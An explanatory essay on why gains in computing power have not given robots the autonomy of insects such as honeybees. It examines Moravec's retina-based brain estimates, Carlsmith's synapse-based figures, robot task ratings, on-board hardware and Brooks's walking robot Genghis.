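# Why computing power has not given robots the autonomy of animals, and what that means for forecasting robotics

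## The gap between computing power and what robots can do alone

An autonomous robot is a machine that perceives its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person at the controls. Engineers have tried to build such machines since shortly after the Second World War, and for decades one obvious obstacle was that computers were slow. Computers then became fast, and in his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec concluded that they had just enough power to work like the nervous system of an insect. Yet no robot finds its own fuel, gets around on its own and builds its own shelter, as many insects do. This gap matters for forecasting because some well-known predictions about robots, including Moravec's, derived their dates from the computing power of animal brains.

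A worker honeybee is a good benchmark for robots. Its brain weighs about a thousandth of a gram, according to *Imaging Live Bee Brains using Minimally-Invasive Diagnostic Radioentomology*, and estimates of its neuron count range from about 810,000 in *Arthropod spatial cognition* to about 960,000 in *Pollen Alters Amino Acid Levels in the Honey Bee Brain*. The bee gets carbohydrate from nectar, and amino acids and fats from pollen. It forages up to several kilometres from the nest, and if experimenters move it partway through a trip, it still flies home by the most direct route, often a short cut it has never used. It has to learn the area first. *A Novel Thermal-Visual Place Learning Paradigm for Honeybees (Apis mellifera)* describes two days of orientation flights before a young bee forages, and many bees displaced by experimenters during those days cannot get back. The bee also helps to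 build comb, using wax from glands in its abdomen, as *Honeybee adaptability to square comb foundation* explains.

An ordinary commercial mobile robot has a processor far faster than Moravec thought an insect needed. But it charges at a dock that someone bought and wired up, often steers by a map that someone prepared, and waits for a technician when a wheel jams. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a paper from a workshop of about seventy researchers and programme managers, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) point out that the most capable robot in a typical household is a vacuum cleaner that bumps into furniture and regularly needs rescuing.

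The comparison is slightly unfair to the robot, because building comb and filling it with honey takes a whole colony, and single insects often fail. Moravec mentions ants that lose their way when a scent trail breaks and moths that mistake a streetlight for the moon. A colony can survive losing some foragers, but a warehouse owner expects every robot to come back.

### What the terms mean

"Computing power" can mean a speed or a total, and the two are easily confused. The speed is the number of operations a machine performs per second. Older writing on robots gives it in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is a step as small as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the answer in memory. Newer writing usually uses FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. The total is training compute, the number of operations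 used to train a model, which is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, relates computing speed to total training compute by treating the human brain as a network that learns over a lifetime. He estimates the brain's speed at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A person lives for roughly a billion (10⁹) seconds before the age of 30, so the total is between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A robot's computing speed helps determine whether it can react in time to catch a falling cup, while its training compute measures how much calculation went into learning to catch it.

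The fastest computers are in data centres. A robot's on-board computer has to share the robot's battery, get rid of its own heat, and be light enough for the legs or wheels to carry. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that powering the electronics is less of a problem on wheels than on legs, since a wheeled robot can carry more. Splitting the work between on-board and remote computers is an old way around these limits. For his 1999 test robot, Moravec planned to put a laptop on board and link it by radio to a faster desktop computer elsewhere.

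Autonomy here means perceiving, deciding and acting without human control during the task. A factory arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames is not autonomous, because it follows a script. A teleoperated robot is not autonomous either, because a person steers it from a distance. Since the definition covers only the task itself, a floor-cleaning robot can be autonomous while it cleans even if it relies on people for everything before and after.

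Much of the work people do beforehand goes into creating a prepared environment, a place arranged so that a robot can work there. Moravec describes factories that paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to lay guide wires under concrete floors for driverless carts to follow. The carts needed very little computing, but they could go only where the wires ran.

Transfer is a robot's ability to do a task with objects or in places it wasn't trained on, without retraining. A kitchen robot has this ability if it can still do its work when its owner buys new pots.

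Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed without human help. Even 99 per cent can be poor, because a robot that picks up a thousand items a day would need help ten times a day. Moravec reports that customers routinely rejected robots that ran flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in corners or fell down stairs, but were somewhat forgiving if a robot lasted six months. Demonstration videos are a bad guide to reliability because, as Newman warns, the clip might show the one success in a hundred attempts.

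### From sensing to moving

*Embodied AI in Action* (2026), a report on a panel discussion among engineers, uses "embodied AI" to mean systems that "perceive, decide, and act" through a physical device. These steps repeat in a loop. Sensors take measurements, a controller uses them to work out what is around the robot and choose an action, and motors carry it out. By then the scene has changed, partly because of the robot, so the sensors measure again.

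It is easy to overlook how a robot's movement changes what it senses. Webb (2020), in *Robots with insect brains*, describes a wheeled robot that chases small moving targets using a model of neurons in the dragonfly's brain. When a small object crosses the view, the brightness at one point rises and then falls, or the reverse. Detectors across the image respond to that pattern, the strongest response suppresses the others, and the model increases sensitivity where the target should appear next. This works until the robot turns to follow the target. Turning shifts the target in the image, so the prediction is wrong unless the circuit also receives information about the motor command. Neuroscientists had recorded the real neurons in dragonflies that could not move, so they had not encountered this problem. Testing the model on a robot showed that the circuit probably needs this extra input,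 which nobody had looked for.

Many robot builders now use a single neural network for much of the loop. The AI company Anthropic, in work on how well AI models handle robots, describes such networks as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to arm motions. The robot still has to work under the conditions that Zador and colleagues list: continuous control in real time, noisy and partial sensor data, physical consequences for errors and no option to reset. Newman adds the need to plan again after a surprise, such as a stuck bolt or a child who runs into the kitchen. Moravec made a similar point in his 1985 essay *Robots That Rove*, where he pictured the robot roaming the world "looking for just the combination that will mess up your plan".

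A chess program has none of these problems. Someone enters the exact position, the clock allows time to compute a move, and the move always takes effect exactly as chosen.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as seeing and grasping, proved harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as calculation or chess. Moravec described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and other researchers of the time, including Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, said much the same.

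*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) traces the history of this gap. By 1965 computers were proving theorems and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to their computers, but even the best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a tabletop, and many attempts failed. About two decades later, two desk-sized computers from Carnegie Mellon University played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. A machine that could find and move the actual pieces was complex and unreliable.

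His explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Deliberate reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. They don't notice how well they see and walk because everyone else does it too.

Erdil accepts the outline but finds it incomplete, because basic communication is also a very old skill and computers easily beat people at passing information to one another. He argues that for a skill to be hard for computers, it must be old and must also have mattered greatly for survival and reproduction, so that natural selection kept improving it. He also suggests that the paradox surprises people because selection has left most of us about equally good at controlling our muscles, and a task looks easy when nobody is much better at it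 than anyone else.

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, rejects the paradox. He says that nobody has tested it and that a test would need a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss these cases because they hold little interest, and leaving them out is bound to make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. On this reading the paradox is "a statement about what the AI community finds it worthwhile to work on". He also recalls that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning brought a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012. His doubts about machine reasoning outside closed domains such as chess now look weaker, since Zador and colleagues, writing later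 the same year, count solving open problems in mathematics among the things language models do.

His point about the choice of tasks seems right, and it is enough to rule out the paradox as a general forecasting rule. Lambert (2023), in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, had already cautioned that the paradox rests on observation and has no theory behind it. It works better as a description of robotics so far. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still presented the folding of a single towel as news in December 2026. But the range of tasks robots can do is growing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who had set robots a series of tasks admits that he "wildly underestimated" what they could do with cameras, simple grippers and no sense of touch.

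Moravec thought robots mainly lacked computing power, and he never considered the paradox a permanent barrier. In 1999 he said it would count against this view if robots still lacked some specific animal or human skill once their computers could match the whole brain. He saw no evidence of such a skill. He also thought mechanical bodies were already adequate for manual work.

Zador and colleagues argue that robots' bodies are part of the problem. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, and springy tendons and muscles store and release energy in ways that reduce the nervous system's work. Most robots are rigid, and separate teams typically design the body and the controller. If these differences explain much of the gap, robots could still lack animals' skills after their computers match brains in power, even if brains have no unknown special property. Testing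 this requires comparing skills that depend on the body to different degrees.

### Why energy, navigation and construction

An animal that lives unaided has to get energy and find its way, and many have to build as well, so these three tasks serve as tests. They are also useful because they depend on computing, body and surroundings in very different ways.

Whether a robot can get its own energy depends heavily on its body. A bee can run on the nectar it drinks, but a battery-powered robot needs electricity. Finding a charger takes very little computing power. Moravec recalls turtle-like robots, built after the war from simple electronic circuits, that found their way to lighted recharging hutches. But people had built the hutches and supplied the power, and a faster computer would not have changed that.

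Navigation depends most on computing, because the animal or robot has to turn a stream of sensations into an estimate of where it is. Webb explains that ants, bees and wasps keep a running estimate of the way home by adding up their own movements. Aids in the surroundings can reduce the computing needed, as the buried wires did for the factory carts. Navigation without such aids is therefore the fairest test of Moravec's claim about computing power.

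Construction needs a body that can handle material, but it may need less planning than expected. In *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees*, Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2023) gave bees pieces of wax with shallow dents and bumps, like those in half-finished comb. The bees lined up new cells with the dents, which imitated the cleft between two partly built cells. So the unfinished comb guides where bees build next, and a bee does not need a plan of the whole comb in its head. How the overall regularity comes about is still debated, according to *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space*.

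The three tests leave out much of what insects do. Insects also escape predators, mate and, in some species, look after their young, and a robot that fed itself, found its way and built a shelter would still do none of that. Failing the tests is therefore stronger evidence about a robot's autonomy than passing them would be.

### Rating robots task by task

There is little demand for robots that live like animals, so the best systematic evidence concerns commercially useful tasks. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) assessed fourteen tasks in February 2026: five industrial, six household and three navigation. They chose tasks that were economically relevant, used skills that might carry over to other work, and had enough demonstrations or deployments to judge. For each task, they examined the best-performing robot of any shape for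 reliability, speed relative to a human, cost and operating constraints, and transfer. They then rated the task on a five-step scale.

| Rating | What it means |
|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task, and core abilities remain unproven even in controlled settings |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and real-world use is not close |
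| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the necessary abilities in controlled settings with reasonable reliability, so that real-world use becomes thinkable |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or range of operations |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's standards of safety and quality |

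Each rating starts from a written description of a task and the standard for passing it. To pass the IKEA furniture task, for instance, a robot must assemble a piece of furniture whose model it has not trained on, take no more than four times as long as an average person, and produce something sound enough for normal use. A robot that connects the cables in a computer passes only if the computer then starts. Rivière and Denain compare these descriptions with what robots have done, and the choice between the two lowest ratings depends largely on whether some core part of the task remains untried. The ratings therefore depend on how the tasks are defined as well as on what robots have done. The cooking task, for example, includes learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and a less demanding definition could have led to a higher rating.

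The evidence is uneven because companies publish videos more readily than failure rates. Rivière and Denain draw on company figures and interviews with roboticists. Where nobody has released a reliability figure, they sometimes infer one because customers have kept using the machines for years. This inference is reasonable, but it cannot show how much human help kept the machines running.

The scale is also limited as a way to compare robots with animals. Its lower steps measure what robots can do, while its upper steps measure whether anyone has put them to work, and a task can reach production because the site suits the robot. A task can get the top rating even if robots can't do it in an unfamiliar place. None of the fourteen tasks requires a robot to obtain its own energy. Battery life counts as an operating constraint, and someone else charges the robot.

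## Estimating the computing power of animal brains

Moravec based his claim that computers had caught up with insects on the retina, the nervous tissue at the back of the eye. A brain has no clock speed, so comparing it with a computer requires finding a task that nerve cells and programs both do, counting the instructions the program needs, and scaling the result to other brains. The retina suits this method because neuroscientists understand it fairly well and robot builders had already written programs that did similar work.

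### The retina comparison

*Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) describes the human retina as a thin sheet of about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several other kinds of cell to the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre mainly signals whether the brightness of one small patch of the image differs from that of its surroundings (a sign of an edge) or from its own brightness a moment earlier (a sign of motion). The retina therefore makes about a million edge or motion detections per image, and it processes about ten images a second.

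A robot vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions to make one such detection from a video picture. The rest is multiplication:

1. One image takes 100 instructions × 1 million detections, or 100 million instructions.
2. Ten images a second take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. This is the figure for the retina.
3. The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

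These numbers are very round. Two years later, Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that a detection takes "a few hundred" instructions. He also gave the retina different dimensions, which make the brain only about 50,000 times as large as the retina. The two changes roughly cancel, so he still arrived at almost 100 million MIPS. He called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation".

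Extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain is risky because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of any brain tissue does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives retina-based estimates less weight than estimates from neurons and synapses, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He also doubts that anyone knows how much computing it would take to reproduce everything the retina does. Some neural network models of retinal cells imply higher figures than Moravec's, though Carlsmith considers that evidence even weaker.

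Moravec thought chess supported his figure, but his argument depends on how efficiently a human brain can be applied to chess, which nobody has measured. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for the human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. If the brain had ten times the computing power he estimated, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would fit the match result just as well.

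### From humans down to honeybees

In his 2000 article, Moravec put the computing power of a rat's one-gram brain at about 50,000 MIPS. At the same rate per gram, a honeybee's one-milligram brain would have about 50 MIPS. Moravec judged that personal computers in 1999 matched insects but fell short of a goldfish, whose brain weighs a tenth of a gram. By late 2000, high-end personal computers reached 1,000 MIPS, twenty times the honeybee estimate.

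Scaling from humans to bees by neuron count instead of brain weight gives a much higher estimate. Dividing 100 million MIPS among the human brain's 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec used this rate to estimate 100 MIPS for a housefly with 100,000 neurons. At the same rate, a honeybee's 810,000 to 960,000 neurons would need 810 to 960 MIPS, more than sixteen times the estimate by weight.

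The two answers differ because insects pack their neurons tightly. By Moravec's numbers, a human brain holds about 67,000 neurons per milligram and a bee's holds close to a million. Density also varies among insects. *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains* (Stolte, 2021) describes how researchers at the University of Arizona blended whole insect brains and counted the cell nuclei in the liquid. They found about 2 million neurons per milligram in a metallic green sweat bee and 400,000 in a desert harvester ant. A rate per gram would therefore give two insects with equally heavy brains the same computing power, even if one had five times as many neurons.

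So whether the claim about 1999 holds depends on the insect and the method. By neuron count, a computer of that year could match a fly but probably fell a little short of a bee. Moravec also used the word "insect" loosely. In different places he described 1 MIPS as barely insect power, 10 MIPS as equal to middling insects, and 100 MIPS as equal to a housefly.

A more serious difficulty is that, as Moravec conceded, 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons without modelling any individually. That may work for a large brain, where thousands of similar cells share a job, but Wulfila Gronenberg, the senior researcher on the Arizona count, says a small insect may have only one or a few neurons for a particular function.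 The fairy wasp has fewer than 10,000 neurons, enough for fewer than ten of Moravec's thousand-neuron groups, yet Stolte reports that it can fly, walk, mate, find a host and lay its eggs there. The retina comparison may therefore underestimate the computing power needed to match an insect, unless a program can do an insect's work with less computation than the insect's brain uses.

### Three figures for the human brain

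Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power grew a hundredfold over about twenty-five years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) says he made his first estimate in the early 1970s, after finding a mainframe hopelessly slow at judging distance from pairs of pictures. He estimated the number of switching operations in the brain, compared them with the switching in computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations per second. This method treats a switching event in the brain as equivalent to one in a circuit, regardless of what each accomplishes. AI researchers, whose computers then ran at 10⁶ operations per second, thought the estimate terribly pessimistic. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

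In the mid-1980s Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power from the work the retina does, instead of counting switches. He put the retina at 10⁹ operations per second, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10¹³ for the whole brain. This assumes that every neuron does about the same amount of computing. The arithmetic is hard to reconstruct, since the counts in his 1998 chapter (100 million neurons in the retina, 100 billion in the brain) would give only 10¹². The published figure is also unclear, because Carlsmith attributes 10¹⁴ to Moravec's 1988 book, while Moravec remembers 10¹³.

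Moravec last changed his method in the 1990s. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so he scaled by volume and reached 10¹⁴. This assumes that a neuron's computing power is roughly proportional to its size, which is a reasonable guess for a large cell with many connections. For insects, however, it implies that each tiny neuron does very little, which is why a bee comes out at 50 MIPS by weight and nearly 1,000 by neuron count. Moravec chose volume with the human figure in mind, but the choice also lowers the insect figure.

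### Counting neurons and synapses

The main alternative to the retina comparison estimates a brain's computing power from activity at its synapses, the junctions between neurons. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The method estimates how many times per second spikes arrive at synapses across the brain, then multiplies by an assumed number of arithmetic operations per arrival.

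Carlsmith assumes that the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so spikes cross synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. Many earlier estimates used far higher firing rates, sometimes 100 spikes a second, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain them. By one calculation he cites, an average of even 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

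The number of operations needed to represent each spike crossing a synapse is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 operations, which allows for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds and for other complications. Multiplying by the number of crossings per second gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His separate estimates for learning and for determining when each neuron fires also have an upper end of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks other signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, probably adds little.

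The table applies his per-neuron estimates to a honeybee, assuming that the bee has a million neurons and that each takes as much computing power to model as a human neuron. The last four rows cover only the firing decision. If bees had as many synapses per neuron as people do, the synapses would add between 10⁸ and 10¹² FLOP/s.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate | Honeybee's brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, by weight | 50,000 MIPS per gram | 5 × 10⁷ instructions per second |
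| Moravec, by neuron count | 1,000 instructions per second per neuron | 10⁹ instructions per second |
| Simplest artificial neuron, updated 100 times a second | 100 FLOP/s per neuron | 10⁸ FLOP/s |
| Simplified spiking neuron, updated 1,000 times a second | about 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s |
| Model of the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, updated 10,000 times a second | about 10⁶ FLOP/s per neuron | 10¹² FLOP/s |
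| Deep network that imitates a single neuron in fine detail | about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |

The estimates differ enormously, almost entirely because of disagreement about how much detail matters. Carlsmith suspects that the membrane-current model is more detailed than necessary to reproduce what a brain does. If he is right, reproducing what a bee's brain does takes about 10¹² FLOP/s or less. The main evidence he found for a much higher computing requirement is the deep network in the last row, because its builders needed a large network to predict the output of one cell.

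For the human brain, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Less computing power than the brain uses might also be enough. He compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one, which shows how many bricks would be enough, though a cleverer design might use fewer. He also warns that the many published estimates of this type don't independently confirm one another, since they share a method and differ mostly in the synapse counts and firing rates they use.

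### What wiring diagrams can settle

Researchers can test how much detail matters by copying a small nervous system and checking whether the copy behaves like the animal. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the simulation project OpenWorm, told him that no model captured even half of the behaviour the worm's nervous system produces. With only 302 neurons to simulate, computing power can't be the obstacle. A map of connections leaves out how strong each connection is and how each cell responds to its inputs, which are hard to measure in a living animal.

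The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. That year Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron followed the same crude rule. Each neuron added up its incoming signals, let the total leak away over time, and fired when the total crossed a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. When they activated the simulated taste neurons for sugar, activity spread to the motor neurons that a real fly uses to extend its mouthparts and feed.

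The wiring and very simple neurons can therefore be enough for a short chain from taste to movement. This is some evidence for the lower estimates in the table. But the model had no body and its connections didn't change with experience, so it could not show what a fly needs to land on a leaf or remember a place. A bee's ability to learn the area around its nest may depend on the processes that the model leaves out.

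Even a complete record of a system's activity might not explain how it works. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, an old microprocessor. They could observe and alter anything in it. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not usefully explain how the chip processes information, even though engineers fully understand how it does.

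### The computers robots carry

On-board computers are now much faster than the 10 MIPS of Moravec's insect-like robots. The most powerful module in NVIDIA's Jetson line, the Jetson Thor T5000, is made for humanoid and other advanced robots. NVIDIA lists its top speed as 2,070 teraflops, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is twenty times Moravec's estimate for a human brain. In July 2026 NVIDIA announced two smaller Thor modules for early 2027 and named Boston Dynamics, 1X and Amazon Robotics among the firms building on the platform.

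The headline number counts operations on four-bit numbers, which can take at most sixteen values. It is also a "sparse" figure, which the chip reaches only when a regular share of the numbers in a neural network are zeros that it can skip. Without skipping, the speed halves to 1,035 teraflops, and switching to eight-bit numbers as well halves it again, to 517.

Moravec's instructions included additions, comparisons, memory look-ups and jumps to other parts of the program, which programmers could mix in any order. Thor, by contrast, reaches its quoted speed by doing huge batches of identical multiplications and additions. Programs that branch at every step have to run on its ordinary processor cores, whose speed the teraflop figures don't measure. The gap between a machine's specialized and general speeds can be wide, as with Deep Blue, which Moravec rated at 3 million MIPS for chess and about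 a thousand for anything else.

The comparison still has some value, because finding edges in an image is repetitive arithmetic that Thor does well. Carlsmith guesses that eight bits are precise enough to represent the effect of a spike, so the eight-bit figure, 5 × 10¹⁴, seems the fairest to use. It is five times Moravec's human estimate and half of the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. It is also about 500 times the 10¹² FLOP/s in the table's membrane-current row for the honeybee, and only the deep-network row is higher. In raw arithmetic, a robot can carry far more computing power than an insect needs and, by Moravec's measure, more than a person needs.

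### Memory and moving data

By Moravec's own standard, the T5000 has too little memory to match a human brain. He observed that useful computers had always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and he thought brains fitted the pattern. Allowing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, he put human memory at 100 million megabytes. The T5000 has 128 gigabytes, or 128,000 megabytes, about one eight-hundredth as much. A bee with human-like numbers of synapses per neuron would need between one and ten gigabytes, which the T5000 can easily hold.

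Memory speed matters as well as capacity, because the stored numbers have to reach the circuits that do the arithmetic. Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second from memory, so it takes nearly half a second to read everything it holds once. In that time it could do about 240 trillion eight-bit operations, so it has to use each byte it fetches about 1,900 times to keep its arithmetic units busy. Some neural network calculations reuse data heavily, but a simulated brain in which each synapse does one small sum for each spike would leave most of the chip idle.

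NVIDIA's newer modules may have the same limit. The T3000 runs at 865 teraflops, well under half the T5000's speed, but both read memory at 273 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA says the two perform similarly when running large language models and models that control robots. The company doesn't explain why, but one would expect this if performance is limited by how fast the modules read memory rather than how fast they do arithmetic.

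Moravec had run into the problem in 1992, during a sabbatical he spent trying to run a robot mapping program on a machine with 4,096 small processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two grids of data, and the processors spent so long passing numbers to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. People who simulate brains have had similar problems. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who built a very large brain simulation, couldn't store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

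Carlsmith therefore cautions against reading his figures as a list of computers that could match a person. The figures assume enough memory and fast enough connections to keep every arithmetic unit in use.

### Running a program and finding it

All these estimates are of the computing power needed to run a brain's program once someone has that program. An insect gets much of its program from its genome. Moravec noted that a few hundred million bits are enough to specify how each of an insect's neurons connects, which is less data than many phone apps contain. That information evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers have to find an equivalent program by writing code, training a network or copying the animal, and a faster on-board computer doesn't provide one.

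Training a network can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec expected something like this, and imagined factory computers with perhaps a thousand times the power of a robot's own, which would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into every machine sold.

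Researchers disputed from the start whether computing speed was the bottleneck. When Moravec's 1998 essay appeared, the researcher Robin Hanson pointed out that its examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing speed held those fields back. Those researchers had chosen problems that they believed were limited by a lack of knowledge. If they were right about those problems, faster machines would not bring progress on them at the same pace. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He wrote that most of our intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge".

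## Have machines reached the level of insects?

The claim that machines have reached the level of insects can mean three things: that a machine has as much computing power as an insect's nervous system, that it does one task as well as an insect, or that it can live unaided as an insect does. By most estimates, robots passed insects in computing power long ago. Machines now match or beat insects at some single tasks, but no machine lives unaided.

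Computing power alone doesn't guarantee even one skill, as the attempts to simulate the 302-neuron worm showed, and being able to do single tasks isn't enough to live unaided. Laboratories usually test one task at a time and begin each attempt with a charged robot in working order. An animal has to do its tasks one after another, and each affects the next. A bee that searches too long for flowers may not have the energy to fly home. The risk of failure also grows with the number of steps. A robot that has a 99 per cent chance of completing each step, and can't recover when one fails, has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred in a row.

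### Moravec's graph and Bostrom's aside

In *Mind Children*, Moravec printed a graph of the computing power of animals' brains and wrote that laboratory computers were roughly equal to the nervous systems of insects. He also compared behaviour, writing that the best machines of the day had minds "more like those of insects than humans". He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years.

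He didn't test a machine against an insect. Elsewhere he used "insect-level" for particular behaviours, such as following a scent trail or flying towards a light, and robots could do things of that kind. But the turtle-like robots built after the Second World War already steered towards lights. If seeking a light is enough, machines reached insect level decades before computers had the computing power of an insect.

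The philosopher Nick Bostrom dated insect-level machines earlier than Moravec did. His 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* argues that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s because the hardware was too weak. He thought human-like performance needed at least 10¹⁴ operations per second, and possibly 10¹⁷. He wrote that computers of the 1970s had about as much power as insects and "also achieved approximately insect-level intelligence", but he didn't name a program or an insect to support the comparison.

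Even the part about computing power is doubtful, because the date depends on the insect, the computer and the method. By Moravec's reckoning, AI researchers' computers in the early 1970s had barely the power of an insect, but in 1999 he described insect-level power as a recent development in personal computers. A milestone that can fall in the 1970s, the 1980s or the 1990s is a poor basis for predicting when machines will reach the next one.

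### Brooks's walking robots

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took the comparison with insects much more seriously. He planned to build machines with the intelligence of insects and then work up to human intelligence, an approach he called "nouvelle AI". His best-known insect-like robot was Genghis, a six-legged machine weighing about a kilogram, which he described in *A Robot That Walks* (1989).

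Each of its legs had two motors, one to swing the leg forwards and backwards and one to raise and lower it. No part of the controller planned a route or worked out where all the feet should go. Instead, Brooks wired together 57 very small programs that passed simple messages to one another. Walking came about roughly as follows:

1. A timing program told the legs, in turn, to lift.
2. Whenever a leg was in the air, a reflex swung it forwards.
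3. Another program added up how far forward or back all the legs were. When one leg swung forwards, it moved the others back a little to compensate. Because their feet were on the ground, this pushed the body forwards.
4. The raised leg came down, and the next one lifted.

Brooks then added more layers without replacing the working ones. One layer adjusted the legs to the load on them, which helped on rough ground. When whiskers at the front touched an obstacle, the robot lifted its forelegs higher. Infrared sensors detected warm, moving things, so Genghis could stand still until a person walked by and then follow them.

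Genghis walked over uneven ground using only a few small on-board processors, which was a real achievement. Insects do this too, so the robot was evidence that a machine could have some of their skill at walking without anything like their computing power. But Genghis could do almost none of the things that insects use walking for. It kept no map, so it could not go back to a place it had left. It had nothing to grip with, so it could not build, and it relied on people to charge its batteries.

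In the early 1990s Brooks moved on to a humanoid robot called Cog. He had made some progress in getting robots to walk and deal with obstacles, but he left largely unsolved the problems of getting them to feed themselves, find their way home and build things.

### Bees against image classifiers

None of these claims involved comparing the scores of an insect and a machine on similar tasks. Eleni Shor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as guicost, made that comparison for bees and image-recognition models in 2021, during an internship at Open Philanthropy. She wanted to check an assumption behind Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which forecasts AI from the computing power of brains. Cotra had suggested that vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks and used a similar amount of computing.

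Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees only a few examples of each category and then sorts new pictures. She chose it mainly because researchers had studied it in both bees and machines, but she also thought the ability to learn new tasks quickly might matter for powerful AI.

Her source for the bees was *Grouping of visual objects by honeybees*, a 2004 paper by Zhang, Srinivasan and colleagues. In the experiment, a bee entered a maze of three chambers and saw a sample picture on the first inner wall. It flew through a hole in that wall and looked through a transparent partition at four more pictures, each with a tube beside it. The tube by the matching picture led to sugar water. The experimenters counted the first tube the bee landed on as its answer.

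Training took three days, and each bee made about 80 rewarded visits. The pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training the correct picture was always identical to the sample. The experimenters kept changing its position so that the bees couldn't memorize a place, and they ran a control with four identical pictures to check that the bees weren't finding the sugar by smell.

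In the hardest test, no picture was identical to the sample, so a bee that had seen one landscape had to choose a different landscape from four new pictures. The bees were right about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, although nobody had trained them to match by category. They also got sugar for correct answers during the test, so they could have kept learning. To limit this, the experimenters tested them two visits at a time, with more of the original training in between.

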